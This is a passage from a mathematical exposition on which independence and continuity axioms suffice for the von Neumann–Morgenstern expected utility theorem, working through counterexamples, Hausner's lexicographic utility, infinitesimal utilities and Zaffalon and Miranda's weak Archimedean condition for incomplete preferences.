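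The three-level ranking confirms part of the conjecture. With outcomes b, m and w, it puts b for certain at the top, w for certain at the bottom and all other lotteries tied in the middle. It satisfies weak independence and solvability, but no utility function represents it. So adding solvability, or Ozbek's weaker axiom, to weak independence does not guarantee a utility function. However, a topological axiom is not necessary. Ozbek's framework always has a middle level, so the ordinary Archimedean axiom, which does not mention closed sets, is enough.

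### A stronger Archimedean axiom

Some authors use the name "Archimedean" for a stronger condition, which does rule out the two counterexamples. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, require that if p ≻ q, then for every lottery r there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1−α)r ≻ q and p ≻ βq + (1−β)r.

This means that mixing a small enough amount of another lottery into p or q cannot remove the preference. The condition applies whenever one lottery is better than another, so a ranking with two levels no longer satisfies it automatically.

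On the any-chance ranking, let p and r be b, and let q be w. Then b would have to be better than some mixture of w and b, but all such mixtures are as good as b. On the any-risk ranking, let r be w instead. Then some mixture of b and w would have to be better than w, but no such mixture is better than w.

Uyanik and Khan say in a footnote that, for complete and transitive preferences, independence makes their condition equivalent to the usual one about three lotteries. This is correct for strict or two-way independence. But they define independence in one direction only, and the any-chance ranking is then a counterexample, because it satisfies weak independence and the usual condition but violates their stronger one. Their expected utility theorem is unaffected, since it relies on the stronger condition.

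Even closely related papers differ on which version is standard. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) describes the stronger version as the one authors usually assume. Uyanik and Khan, writing without Galaabaatar, call it slightly stronger than the standard one.

### Armstrong's champion

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong came across a ranking of the any-chance type when he asked what could go wrong for someone who gave up continuity. He saw little harm in a person caring first about money and using a second good only to break ties, because in practice money would nearly always decide. He thought someone would be worse off if they aimed to have had, at some point, a chance of becoming world heavyweight boxing champion, and did not care whether they won the title. Armstrong noted that this rule makes no difference in real life,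 where everyone already has some tiny chance of the title, but that it could in a simplified model.

A reader asked Armstrong to state the example formally, and suspected that it violated independence rather than continuity. Armstrong answered with the 0-or-1 score used above for the any-chance ranking, with the title as b. He showed that the ranking satisfies weak independence and noted that it violates the strict form. He had seen both forms in reference works and had a strong hunch that they were equivalent given the other axioms. The reader agreed and suggested that anyone who drops continuity should assume both forms.

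An outcome is supposed to include everything the person cares about, and the would-be champion cares about having had a chance. We could therefore distinguish "no title, after a real chance" from "no title, and never a chance". If they give the first outcome a high utility, they might maximise expected utility after all. But expected utility theory also requires them to rank a lottery that gives "no title, after a real chance" with probability 1, and it is hard to see what that lottery would be. Armstrong's score avoids this difficulty by keeping the outcomes simple and building the concern with chances into the ranking.

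Armstrong's argument for continuity depends on which continuity axiom he means. Mixture continuity rules out the example and every ranking of the any-chance type, but the Archimedean axiom does not rule out the example. Armstrong treated continuity and the Archimedean axiom as the same. If we use the Archimedean axiom, the reader's suspicion was right, and strict independence is what excludes the example.

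Armstrong defended an axiom by arguing that it is sufficient to exclude certain foolish preferences. Another reader objected that a principle should count as an axiom of rational choice only if it is necessary for excluding them. The champion example supports this objection, because strict independence excludes the foolish preference in it without continuity. Someone who already accepts strict independence gets no further reason from the example to accept continuity.

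Whether the two forms of independence are equivalent also depends on the continuity axiom. With mixture continuity they are equivalent, since either form then leads to expected utility, which implies the other form. The table above shows this for two outcomes, where the only rankings with mixture continuity are expected utility and total indifference. With the Archimedean axiom, strict independence still implies weak independence, as the proof of the theorem showed, but the champion example satisfies only the weak form. The two forms are again equivalent if some lottery lies strictly between the best and the worst outcome, so equivalence fails only for rankings with two levels, such as Armstrong's example.

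Armstrong also looked for a ranking that satisfies strict independence but not the weak form. He started with an expected-utility maximiser who prefers B to A, then declared A and B equally good. He soon noticed that this violates transitivity, because an even chance of A or B is still better than A and worse than B, which is impossible if A and B are equally good. A suitable ranking does exist, but it violates the Archimedean axiom. The person in Step 3 of the proof, who finds b and m equally good until there is some chance of w, has preferences of this kind.

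Armstrong asked whether there would still be a utility function, perhaps with values other than ordinary real numbers, if we assume both forms of independence but drop continuity. The reader put the probability at 60 to 80 percent. Under completeness, strict and indifference independence together amount to two-way independence. McCarthy and colleagues report a theorem that preferences satisfy two-way independence exactly when they follow the expected value of some function whose values are vectors with an order on them. So the answer to Armstrong's question is yes, although the utilities may no longer fit on a single numerical scale.

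## Which exact versions of the two axioms suffice?

Whether an independence axiom is strong enough for expected utility depends on the continuity axiom paired with it. It also depends on details such as whether a mixing weight may be 0 and whether the same weight must work for all lotteries.

### Which weights the axioms cover

Two-way independence has to exclude the weight α = 0. At that weight both mixtures are r, and r is at least as good as itself. The axiom would then imply p ≿ q for every p and q, so all lotteries would be equally good. Strict independence must exclude α = 0 too, because p ≻ q would then imply r ≻ r, which is impossible. Weak independence and indifference independence hold trivially at α = 0. The weight α = 1 causes no problem, as Parsert and Kaliszyk confirm with a machine-checked proof.

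The Archimedean axiom has to exclude 0 and 1 as values of α and β. If α could be 1 and β could be 0, the two mixtures would be p and r, and the axiom would only restate its premise that p ≻ q ≻ r.

Mixture continuity, by contrast, must include the endpoint weights 0 and 1. The any-chance ranking violates it only because of what happens at weight 0, so the ranking would satisfy a version limited to weights strictly between 0 and 1.

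Solvability applies to weakly ranked lotteries, p ≿ q ≿ r, so it has to allow weights of 0 and 1. Otherwise expected utility would violate it. For example, let p and q both be b, and let r be w. Any mixture with some chance of w is worse than b, so only α = 1 gives a lottery as good as q. Ozbek instead applies the axiom only when p ≻ q ≻ r and requires a weight strictly between 0 and 1. For complete and transitive preferences the two versions are equivalent, because strict rankings rule out weights of 0 and 1, and when q is as good as p or r, one of those weights works.

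### One weight for all lotteries, or a weight for each case

Strict independence covers every α strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose we weakened it so that, whenever p ≻ q, each r only needs some α for which

αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r.

Every ranking that satisfies mixture continuity also satisfies this weakened condition, even if the ranking violates independence. If p ≻ q, mixture continuity guarantees that some lottery z is worse than p and better than q, and that for α close enough to 1, the mixture of p and r is still better than z and the mixture of q and r is still worse than z.

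For example, suppose someone scores each lottery by its chance of b minus the square of its chance of w. Getting m for certain scores 0. A lottery with a 30 percent chance of b, 20 percent of m and 50 percent of w scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so this person prefers it to m. If we mix each half-and-half with w, the scores become −0.25 for m and about −0.41 for the lottery, and the preference reverses. If we mix in only 1 percent of w, the scores are about 0 and 0.04, and the preference stays the same. This person satisfies the weakened condition but does not maximise expected utility.

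Requiring one particular weight, such as ½, to work for all p, q and r is a very different condition. Together with mixture continuity, it implies expected utility, as shown below.

In the Archimedean axiom, the weights have to depend on the lotteries. Suppose w, m and b have utilities 0, 0.001 and 1. The gamble βb + (1−β)w has expected utility β, so it is worse than m only if β is below 0.001. If m instead had utility 0.999, the gamble αb + (1−α)w would be better than m only if α were above 0.999.

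Even for one person, no single β works in every case. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers b to w ranks G(β), the gamble with chance β of b and w otherwise, strictly between them. An axiom with one fixed β would require the mixture βb + (1−β)w to be worse than G(β), but they are the same lottery. Such an axiom would therefore exclude expected utility. It would still allow the any-chance ranking, which has only two levels and so never places one lottery strictly between two others.

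### Which pairs are enough

The table assumes completeness, transitivity and finitely many outcomes. Unless it states otherwise, the independence axioms cover every α strictly between 0 and 1.

| Independence | Continuity | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Archimedean axiom | yes | These are Jensen's axioms, from which we proved the theorem |
| Strict | Solvability | yes | Just above the matching weight the mixture is better than q, and just below it is worse, so the Archimedean axiom follows |
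| Strict | None | no | Lexicographic rankings are exceptions |
| Weak | Archimedean axiom | no | The any-chance ranking is an exception, although the pair is enough if some lottery lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes |
| Weak | Solvability | no | The three-level ranking is an exception |
| Weak | Mixture continuity | yes | Weak independence implies Herstein and Milnor's condition |
| Indifference | Archimedean axiom | no | The any-chance ranking is an exception |
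| Indifference, only at α = ½ | Mixture continuity | yes | This is Herstein and Milnor's theorem |
| Strict, only at α = ½ | Mixture continuity | yes | Together they imply Herstein and Milnor's condition |
| Strict, at some α for each p, q and r | Mixture continuity | no | Mixture continuity already implies this form of independence |

Fishburn (1970) points out in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom, without independence, do not even guarantee a numerical score that ranks the lotteries in order of preference, let alone one that is an expected value.

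### Herstein and Milnor's theorem

Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom looks very weak. They assumed only that if p ∼ q, then ½p + ½r ∼ ½q + ½r, and combined this with mixture continuity. Denti (2015) explains in the lecture notes *Expected Utility* that Herstein and Milnor wanted a continuity axiom that did not presuppose which lotteries are close to each other. Mixture continuity requires only that we know which weights are close.

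The theorem therefore applies to more than lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Qin and Shubik (2015) restate it for any "mixture set", a collection of things that we can mix according to a few rules. Fishburn lists three rules: mixing with weight 1 on p gives p, the order in which we name the two parts does not matter, and if we mix a mixture of p and q with more q, the weights on p multiply.

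Denti warns that the theorem is much harder to prove from this axiom than from two-way independence, and gives only the easier proof. But the main ideas of the harder one can be stated briefly.

**Matching mixtures exist.** Suppose p ≿ q ≿ r. The weights at which a mixture of p and r is at least as good as q form a closed set, and so do the weights at which it is at most as good. Both sets are non-empty, and by completeness they together cover all the weights from 0 to 1. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover an interval without overlapping, so some weight belongs to both. At that weight, the mixture is exactly as good as q.

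**Mixtures of equally good lotteries are equally good.** If p ∼ q, mixing both half-and-half with q gives ½p + ½q ∼ q. Repeating this with the new lottery gives weights of ¼ and ¾, then eighths, and so on. These weights come as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1, so by mixture continuity every mixture of p and q is as good as q.

**An even-chance mixture lies strictly between unequal lotteries.** Suppose p ≻ q, but ½p + ½q is at least as good as p. Then some mixture of ½p + ½q and q is exactly as good as p, and it gives p a weight of at most ½. Let t be the smallest weight for which

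tp + (1−t)q ∼ p.

There is a smallest one because these weights form a closed set, and it is above 0 because p ≻ q. Since ½ lies between t and 1, the lottery ½p + ½q is a mixture of two equally good lotteries, tp + (1−t)q and p. It is therefore as good as p. Now we mix these same two lotteries half-and-half with q. By Herstein and Milnor's axiom, the results are equally good:

(t/2)p + (1−t/2)q ∼ ½p + ½q.

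So the weight t/2 also gives a lottery as good as p, which contradicts the choice of t as the smallest such weight. Therefore p is better than ½p + ½q. A similar argument shows that ½p + ½q is better than q.

We can show by repeated halving that more weight on the better lottery is always better, first for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and then, by continuity, for all weights. We can extend indifference independence from ½ to other weights in the same way. We then replace each outcome with a matching gamble and add up the chances of b, as in the proof from strict independence.

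Strict independence at α = ½ also suffices, because with mixture continuity it implies Herstein and Milnor's axiom. Suppose p ∼ q, but ½p + ½r ≻ ½q + ½r. If some lottery s is better than q, we can improve q by mixing in a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on of s. Each improved version is better than p, so its half-and-half mixture with r is better than ½p + ½r. As the share of s shrinks towards 0, mixture continuity implies that ½q + ½r is at least as good as ½p + ½r, which contradicts the assumption. If no lottery is better than q, we make p slightly worse instead.

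### Splitting independence into parts

Ozbek takes independence apart to see how much of it is necessary. By independence he means strict and indifference independence together. He considers three weaker conditions. Two of them came up with the any-chance ranking: scale independence, which concerns mixtures with w, and betweenness, which concerns mixtures of two lotteries with each other. Betweenness also covers ties, so if p ∼ q, every mixture of them is as good as they are. The third condition is translation independence:

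if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r, then αp + (1−α)s ≿ αq + (1−α)s.

Under this condition, replacing what two mixtures have in common does not change how they compare.

For example, suppose Anna prefers to name the Thai restaurant when tails means cooking at home. If she satisfies translation independence, she also prefers to name it when tails means going to the cinema. But she might still prefer the Italian restaurant if there were no coin toss, because translation independence by itself does not connect preferences between mixtures with preferences between the original lotteries.

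Translation independence gives full independence if we add either of the other two conditions. With scale independence, p ≿ q holds exactly when αp + (1−α)w ≿ αq + (1−α)w, and translation independence lets us replace w with any r. With betweenness, p ≿ q implies αp + (1−α)q ≿ q. We can write the q on the right as αq + (1−α)q, and translation independence then lets us replace the shared part, (1−α)q, with (1−α)r. If q ≻ p, the same steps show that the mixture of q with r is strictly better than that of p with r.

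Scale independence and betweenness do not give full independence. In Ozbek's counterexample, a person first compares the chance of b given that w does not happen, and uses the total chance of avoiding w only to break ties. Compare these lotteries:

| | b | m | w | Chance of b if not w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ½p + ½b | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | about 0.86 |
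| ½q + ½b | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | about 0.92 |

Lottery p is better than q because it is more likely to avoid w, but after we mix both with b, the mixture with q is better. If we mix them with w instead, the mixture with p is better, since w does not affect the first criterion. Replacing b with w in the shared part therefore reverses the preference, which violates translation independence. This person would also give up a certain m for a one-in-a-million chance of b, with w otherwise.

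Ozbek excludes such rankings with an axiom he calls weak continuity. It requires that, for any two outcomes other than w, there are two equally good lotteries, one with a higher chance of the first outcome and the other with a higher chance of the second. The two lotteries may also differ in their chance of w, but they must give every other outcome the same chance. The person in the example violates this axiom because they never find two different lotteries equally good.

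Ozbek's first theorem is that scale independence, betweenness and weak continuity are together equivalent to expected utility. For three outcomes, we can follow the proof with numbers. Suppose someone finds these two lotteries equally good:

- p gives b with probability 0.10, m with probability 0.60 and w with probability 0.30.
- q gives b with probability 0.40, m with probability 0.10 and w with probability 0.50.

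A 50-point difference in the chance of m makes up for a 30-point difference in the chance of b, which suggests a utility of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for m. To confirm this, we move both lotteries directly away from w. Lottery p is a mixture of w with a lottery p′ that gives b, m and w with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.78 and 0.09. Lottery q is a mixture, at the same weight, of w with a lottery q′ whose probabilities are about 0.52, 0.13 and 0.35. By scale independence, p′ and q′ are equally good.

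In the probability triangle, the line through p′ and q′ runs from m for certain to G(0.6). By betweenness, all the lotteries on it are equally good, so m ∼ G(0.6). We can reach this line from any other lottery by moving towards or away from w, and how far we have to move determines the lottery's expected utility. For example, G(0.3) is an even-chance mixture of G(0.6) and w.

With weak continuity, any two of the three parts of independence are enough, but translation independence alone is not. In another of Ozbek's examples, people compare lotteries by expected utility, but they find two lotteries with the same expected utility equally good only if their chances of one particular outcome differ by a rational number. Otherwise, a tie-breaking rule makes one of them better. Replacing a shared part doesn't change this difference, so translation independence holds. But if we mix both lotteries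 with w at an irrational weight, a nonzero rational difference becomes irrational, and the two are no longer equally good.

A stronger continuity axiom excludes this case. Ozbek's second theorem uses strong continuity, which requires that for all p, q, r and s, the weights at which αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)s form a closed set. In mixture continuity only one side of the comparison changes with α, and here both do. With strong continuity, either of the following is equivalent to expected utility:

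- translation independence at α = ½
- scale independence and betweenness at α = ½

The first of these also follows from Herstein and Milnor's theorem, and needs only mixture continuity. Suppose p ≿ q, and let M be ½p + ½q. Both q and M contain ½q. If q were better than M, replacing that shared half with p would make M better than p. Then q ≻ M ≻ p, which contradicts p ≿ q. So M ≿ q, and replacing the shared half with r gives ½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r. When p and q are equally good, this holds in both directions, so the two mixtures are equally good, which is Herstein and Milnor's axiom.

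### What Ozbek assumes and what he leaves open

Ozbek always assumes at least three outcomes, with b better and w worse than every lottery that has some chance of a middling outcome. This assumption already excludes the any-chance ranking, on which m is as good as b, and it excludes the any-risk ranking for the same reason. We therefore cannot use his framework to test whether a version of independence is strong enough to exclude these rankings.

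He leaves open whether strict independence can replace scale independence and betweenness in his first theorem. A short argument shows that it can. He does show that the strict half of scale independence is not enough, even with full betweenness, but that condition covers only mixtures with w, while strict independence covers mixtures with every lottery.

First, strict independence implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each of them. Suppose p ∼ q, but some mixture M = αp + (1−α)q is better than both. M is also equal to αM + (1−α)M. Replacing the first M in this mixture with p makes it worse, and replacing the second with q makes it worse again. But the result is αp + (1−α)q, which is M, so M would be worse than itself. The same reasoning applies if M is worse than both.

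Next, take a middling outcome m. By weak continuity, there are two equally good lotteries that trade chances of m against chances of b, at a rate of, say, 0.6 points of b for each point of m. Every lottery on the line segment between them is equally good. Suppose that a chance h of m, with w otherwise, were better than a chance 0.6h of b, with w otherwise. We could mix each, with the same small enough weight, with a suitable third lottery so that both mixtures lie on the segment. By strict independence, the first mixture would be better than the second, but all lotteries on the segment are equally good. The same argument rules out the chance of b being better, so the two are equally good for every h.

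This step requires lotteries on the segment that have some chance of w. The segment contains such lotteries unless both ends consist only of m and b. But then the end with more b would be better, since b ≻ m.

Finally, let p be any lottery, with expected utility EU(p) on these rates. Mixing p with a large chance of w gives a mixture of equally good lotteries, each giving a small chance of a single outcome and w otherwise, so the result is as good as G(EU(p)) mixed with the same chance of w. If p were better or worse than G(EU(p)), strict independence would make one of these two mixtures better than the other. So p ∼ G(EU(p)), and the person maximises expected utility.

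The argument relies on Ozbek's assumption that b is strictly the best outcome. Without it, the person from Step 3 of the original proof, who finds b and m equally good until there is some chance of w, is a counterexample. This person satisfies strict independence, and satisfies weak continuity because b and m are tied, but does not maximise expected utility.

Ozbek also asks whether the Archimedean axiom implies weak continuity in general. It does for any ranking that satisfies betweenness. If one outcome is better than another and both are better than w, betweenness ensures that putting more weight on the better outcome always improves its mixture with w. By the argument of Step 2, the Archimedean axiom then implies that some such mixture is exactly as good as the other outcome. If the two outcomes are equally good, they are already the required pair. So the question remains open only for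 rankings that violate betweenness, and the Archimedean axiom can replace weak continuity in Ozbek's first theorem.

### Replacing continuity with ties

Bauch replaces continuity with a condition that concerns only equally good lotteries. He assumes two-way independence and shows that, with n outcomes, continuity is equivalent to the existence of n−1 equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane. With three outcomes, a hyperplane is a line in the probability triangle, so any two different, equally good lotteries are enough. With four outcomes, it is a plane in the probability tetrahedron, so we need three equally good lotteries that do not lie on one line.

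The proof for three outcomes begins by extending a tie between p and q along the whole line through them. We already know that lotteries between p and q are as good as they are. Let s be a lottery on the line beyond q, so that q = αp + (1−α)s for some α. Since p ∼ q, we can replace p with q in this mixture:

q ∼ αq + (1−α)s.

The left-hand side can also be written as αq + (1−α)q. The two sides then differ only in that one has q where the other has s, so q ∼ s by two-way independence.

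Independence also makes every parallel line in the triangle a set of equally good lotteries. If a small step from one line to another is an improvement anywhere, by independence a step in the same direction is an improvement everywhere, so the lines get steadily better from one side of the triangle to the other. If no step in either direction is an improvement, all lotteries are equally good. Either way, expected utility represents the ranking.

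Suppose someone's preferences satisfy two-way independence, and they prefer b to w and find m exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of b and a 40 percent chance of w. These assumptions determine how they rank every pair of lotteries over the three outcomes. We don't have to assume separately that their preferences are continuous.

With four outcomes, one tie is not enough to guarantee expected utility. Suppose two outcomes, b and b′, are equally good and better than the other two, m and w. Someone prefers whichever lottery has the smaller chance of w and, if those chances are equal, the one with the smaller chance of m. Two-way independence holds, but the ranking is lexicographic. All lotteries as good as b lie on the line between b and b′, so there is no third lottery of the kind Bauch's condition requires. With only two outcomes, the condition asks for a single lottery and is trivially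 true, so two-way independence gives expected utility without any continuity axiom.

The ties alone do not imply continuity. Bauch describes a person who finds all lotteries that give a particular outcome a chance of exactly 50 percent equally good, and ranks all others lexicographically. This person has enough ties but violates independence. Strict independence would not be enough in his theorem either. The person from Step 3 satisfies it and has the one tie that three outcomes require, but their preferences are not continuous.

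## What if the worst outcome is infinitely worse than the rest?

Someone who satisfies two-way independence but no continuity axiom can treat w as infinitely worse than every other outcome. The economist John Chipman used such preferences to model investors who fear bankruptcy. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) describe such an investor in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*. The investor always prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of ruin. If two lotteries have the same chance of ruin, the investor prefers the one with the higher expected wealth.

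This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Let w be ruin, let m and b be a smaller and a larger fortune, and suppose that the investor breaks ties by expected utility, with utility 0.6 for m and 1 for b. A 99 percent chance of b is then better than a 99 percent chance of m, if the outcome is otherwise w in both cases. But both are better than a 98 percent chance of b with w otherwise, because they carry less risk of ruin.

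### Why independence holds and continuity fails

The investor satisfies two-way independence because both criteria are linear in the probabilities. If p(w) is the chance of w in lottery p, then the chance of w in the mixture αp + (1−α)r is

αp(w) + (1−α)r(w).

The r terms cancel when we compare this mixture with αq + (1−α)r, as they do with expected utility. The investor therefore ranks the mixtures just as they rank p and q, using the first criterion, or the second criterion if there is a tie on the first.

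The Archimedean axiom fails whenever there are three outcomes with b ≻ m ≻ w. It requires some mixture of b and w to be better than m, but every such mixture has some chance of w, and m for certain has none. The investor prefers m to b with a one-in-a-billion chance of w, and would still prefer m if that chance were a billion times smaller. The mixture is better than m only when α = 1, which leaves no chance of w. Solvability also fails, because no mixture of b and w is exactly as good as m. Mixture continuity fails too, as on the any-risk ranking, because the weights at which the mixture is at most as good as m include every number from 0 up to 1 but not 1 itself.

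We cannot reproduce this ranking by giving w a very low utility. Suppose b has utility 1, m has 0 and w has −999,999. An expected-utility maximiser then prefers a gamble between b and w to m for certain whenever the chance of w is below one in a million. Lowering the utility of w makes this threshold smaller but never reduces it to zero. In the probability triangle, it makes the indifference lines steeper. On the lexicographic ranking, each lottery is better than every lottery further right and every lottery directly below it. No two different lotteries are equally good, so there are no indifference lines.

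This failure cannot occur with only two outcomes, b and w. The chance of b is then 1 minus the chance of w, so anyone who minimises the chance of w also maximises the chance of b, and so maximises ordinary expected utility. The tie-breaking criterion never applies, since two lotteries with the same chance of w are the same lottery. One difference in value can be infinitely larger than another only if there are two differences, and with b and w there is only one. A middling outcome, m, adds a second, and the investor regards the step from w to m as infinitely larger than the step from m to b.

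### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that dropping continuity always leads to rankings of this general form. He showed that, when there are finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and two-way independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁, u₂, …, u_K that rank lotteries in the following way. For all lotteries p and q, p ≻ q exactly when p has the higher expected utility on the first function for which their expected utilities differ. If their expected utilities are the same on every function, the two lotteries are equally good.

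For Chipman's investor, u₁ is −1 for w and 0 for the other outcomes, so a higher expected value of u₁ means a smaller chance of ruin. The second function, u₂, is 0.6 for m and 1 for b. Ordinary expected utility is the case where K is 1.

Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof. As in Bauch's proof, two-way independence implies that if a change in the probabilities improves one lottery, it improves every lottery where it is possible. Any combination of these improvements is also an improvement, so the set of all improvements is a convex cone. It does not contain the change that leaves every probability as it is.

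A standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, then gives us a linear function, u₁, that is never negative for an improvement and is positive for at least one. Every change that raises the expected value of u₁ is an improvement, and every change that lowers it makes the lottery worse. The changes that do not affect it form a space with one dimension fewer, in which we can repeat the argument to find u₂, and so on until no improvements remain.

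For Chipman's investor, the improvements in the probability triangle are all the moves to the left and all the moves straight up. A vertical line separates them from the moves that make things worse. We use this line to find u₁, which leaves only the moves along the line for u₂ to rank.

Because probabilities sum to one, lotteries over n outcomes vary in n−1 dimensions, so the process stops after at most n−1 steps. Three outcomes allow at most two levels of utility. Two outcomes allow only one, which is why two-way independence alone was enough for expected utility with two outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes there may be infinitely many levels, for example if someone regards each outcome in an endless series as infinitely better than the one before.

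Fishburn gives a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) and explains where the levels come from. He sorts preference intervals, which are pairs of lotteries with one better than the other, into classes. Roughly, two intervals are in the same class if neither is infinitely larger than the other. Each class corresponds to one level of utility. For Chipman's investor, the intervals from w to m and from w to b are in one class, and the interval from m to b is in a lower one.

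The utilities at each level are unique up to scale and zero point, as in the ordinary theorem, but we can also add any multiple of a higher level's utilities to a lower level's. Blume and colleagues, for instance, give ruin a value of −1 on the scale of wealth, but they could have used −1,000 or +1,000. The investor consults this scale only when two lotteries have the same chance of ruin, so the value of ruin affects both equally.

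### Infinitesimal utilities

We can also represent these preferences with one utility per outcome if we use a larger number system. The hyperreal numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic but include infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 and smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and give b utility 1, m utility 1 − 0.4ε and w utility 0. The expected utility of a lottery is then

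1 − (probability of w) − 0.4ε × (probability of m).

Any ordinary difference in the chance of w outweighs the last term, which matters only when the chances of w are equal. For example, a lottery that gives w with a chance of one in a billion and b otherwise has an expected utility one billionth below 1, while that of m is only infinitesimally below 1.

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg 2009) proves that the two representations are equivalent for a hierarchy of infinitely good outcomes. Herzberg assumes that the ordinary theorem already applies to lotteries without these outcomes. He then adds the infinitely good outcomes one at a time, assuming that any chance of the new one is better than every lottery without it. At each step, the chance of the new outcome becomes the first number in the list, and the person compares the rest of the lottery as before. His proof is much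 shorter than Hausner's because he assumes the hierarchy that Hausner had to derive. In the hyperreal version, the infinitely good outcomes have utilities I, I², I³ and so on, where I is an infinite number.

Herzberg's main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good. Here the other half of the Archimedean axiom fails. If b is salvation, a mixture of b and w is better than m however small the chance of b, so no mixture is worse than m except w itself.

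### Judging a lottery by its worst possible outcome

A cautious person might instead compare lotteries only by their worst possible outcomes, ignoring the probabilities. This rule is often called maximin. With three outcomes, it sorts lotteries into three levels. Getting b for certain is best, any lottery with some chance of m but none of w comes next, and any lottery with some chance of w is at the bottom.

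The rule violates strict independence. Although b is better than m, an even chance of b or w is exactly as bad as an even chance of m or w, because w is the worst possible outcome of both. Lehmann points out in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* (2001) that this happens on every version of the rule, so none of them can be lexicographic in Hausner's sense. The Archimedean axiom fails too, since b ≻ m ≻ w but no mixture of b and w that gives w any chance is better than m. Weak independence still holds, because the worst outcome of a mixture is the worse of the two worst outcomes of its parts.

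Lehmann studies a less extreme version that does use probabilities. If two lotteries have the same worst possible outcome, the one less likely to produce it is better. A 1 percent chance of w is then better than a 2 percent chance, as it is for Chipman's investor. But suppose two gambles both carry a 1 percent chance of w, and one otherwise gives b while the other gives m. The investor prefers the one with b, but on Lehmann's version they are equally good. This version therefore also violates strict independence.

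The table uses three outcomes to compare the original worst-case rule with the lexicographic ranking and the two rankings that satisfy the Archimedean axiom but are not expected-utility rankings. On the any-chance ranking, only getting w for certain is bad. On the any-risk ranking, any chance of w is as bad as w for certain. The first rows apply each ranking to particular choices.

| | Any-chance | Any-risk | Lexicographic | Worst-case |
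|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for certain | b ∼ m ≻ w | b ∼ m ≻ w | b ≻ m ≻ w | b ≻ m ≻ w |
| m for certain, or b with a one-in-a-billion chance of w | equally good | m is better | m is better | m is better |
| b with a 1 percent chance of w, or with a 2 percent chance | equally good | equally good | 1 percent is better | equally good |
| Weak independence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict independence | no | no | yes | no |
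| Archimedean axiom | yes | yes | no | no |
| Solvability | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mixture continuity | no | no | no | no |

### A weaker Archimedean condition for incomplete preferences

All these rankings are complete. When people can't compare every pair of lotteries, the Archimedean axiom can fail even if they regard nothing as infinitely bad. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) use a worst outcome to identify and repair the problem. Their theory covers lotteries that depend on an uncertain state of the world, such as which horse wins a race, but a single state is enough to show the main idea.

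Zaffalon and Miranda assume that "better" is transitive, that no lottery is better than itself, and that p is better than q exactly when every mixture of p with a third lottery is better than the same mixture of q. They also assume that every other lottery is better than w, the worst outcome. So moving probability from w to any other outcome is always an improvement. They call p objectively preferred to q if p gives every outcome other than w at least as high a probability as q does, and at least one of them a higher probability. Everyone who satisfies the assumptions prefers p to q in these cases, whatever they think about the other outcomes.

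Now consider someone who has only these preferences, because they have no opinion about how b compares with m. Take the following lotteries:

| | b | m | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| q | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.99p + 0.01w | 0.495 | 0.198 | 0.307 |

The person prefers p to q and q to w. By the Archimedean axiom, they should still prefer p to q when p is mixed with some small chance of w. But any chance of w lowers the probability of m below 0.2, and they have no opinion about whether the extra chance of b makes up for the lost chance of m. The usual axiom is too strong here because it forces them to form one. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that someone with only objective preferences satisfies the axiom only in the trivial case of one state and two outcomes.

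Their weak Archimedean condition makes an exception for objective preferences. If p is better than q, but not objectively preferred to it, then for some α strictly between 0 and 1,

αp + (1−α)w ≻ q.

The person in the example satisfies this condition because they have no other preferences. Zaffalon and Miranda show that the condition is still strong enough to represent preferences by a set of utility functions. With a single state, p is better than q exactly when p is objectively preferred to q or has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. Some of these functions may give m the same utility as w. The usual axiom rules this out because it also requires every function to put every other outcome strictly above w. For the same reason, the usual axiom cannot allow uncountably many states, whereas the weak condition can.

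Chipman's investor violates even the weak condition. Their preference for b over m is not objective, since b for certain gives m a lower probability, and it disappears when we mix any amount of w into b. However, the weak condition does not exclude every lexicographic ranking. Suppose someone first maximises the chance of b and only then minimises the chance of w. If they prefer p to q because p has the higher chance of b, they still prefer p after we mix a small enough chance of w into it. If the chances of b are equal, the preference is objective, and the condition does not apply. So for complete preferences, the weak condition cannot replace the Archimedean axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

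Zaffalon and Miranda also ask what happens when we add a worst outcome to preferences that did not include one. Suppose someone prefers b to m, and we introduce w, assuming only that it is worse than everything else. Nothing in their original preferences determines how large a chance of w they would accept to get b instead of m. So if we add only the preferences that independence requires, the result violates the weak Archimedean condition. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that this happens whenever the person originally had any preferences.

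We could choose a tolerance, such as one in a thousand, but we could always have chosen a more cautious one, such as one in a million. So there is no smallest Archimedean way to add w. Zaffalon and Miranda conclude that people with Archimedean preferences should have a worst outcome in mind before they compare anything else.

### Lexicographic rewards for agents that act over time

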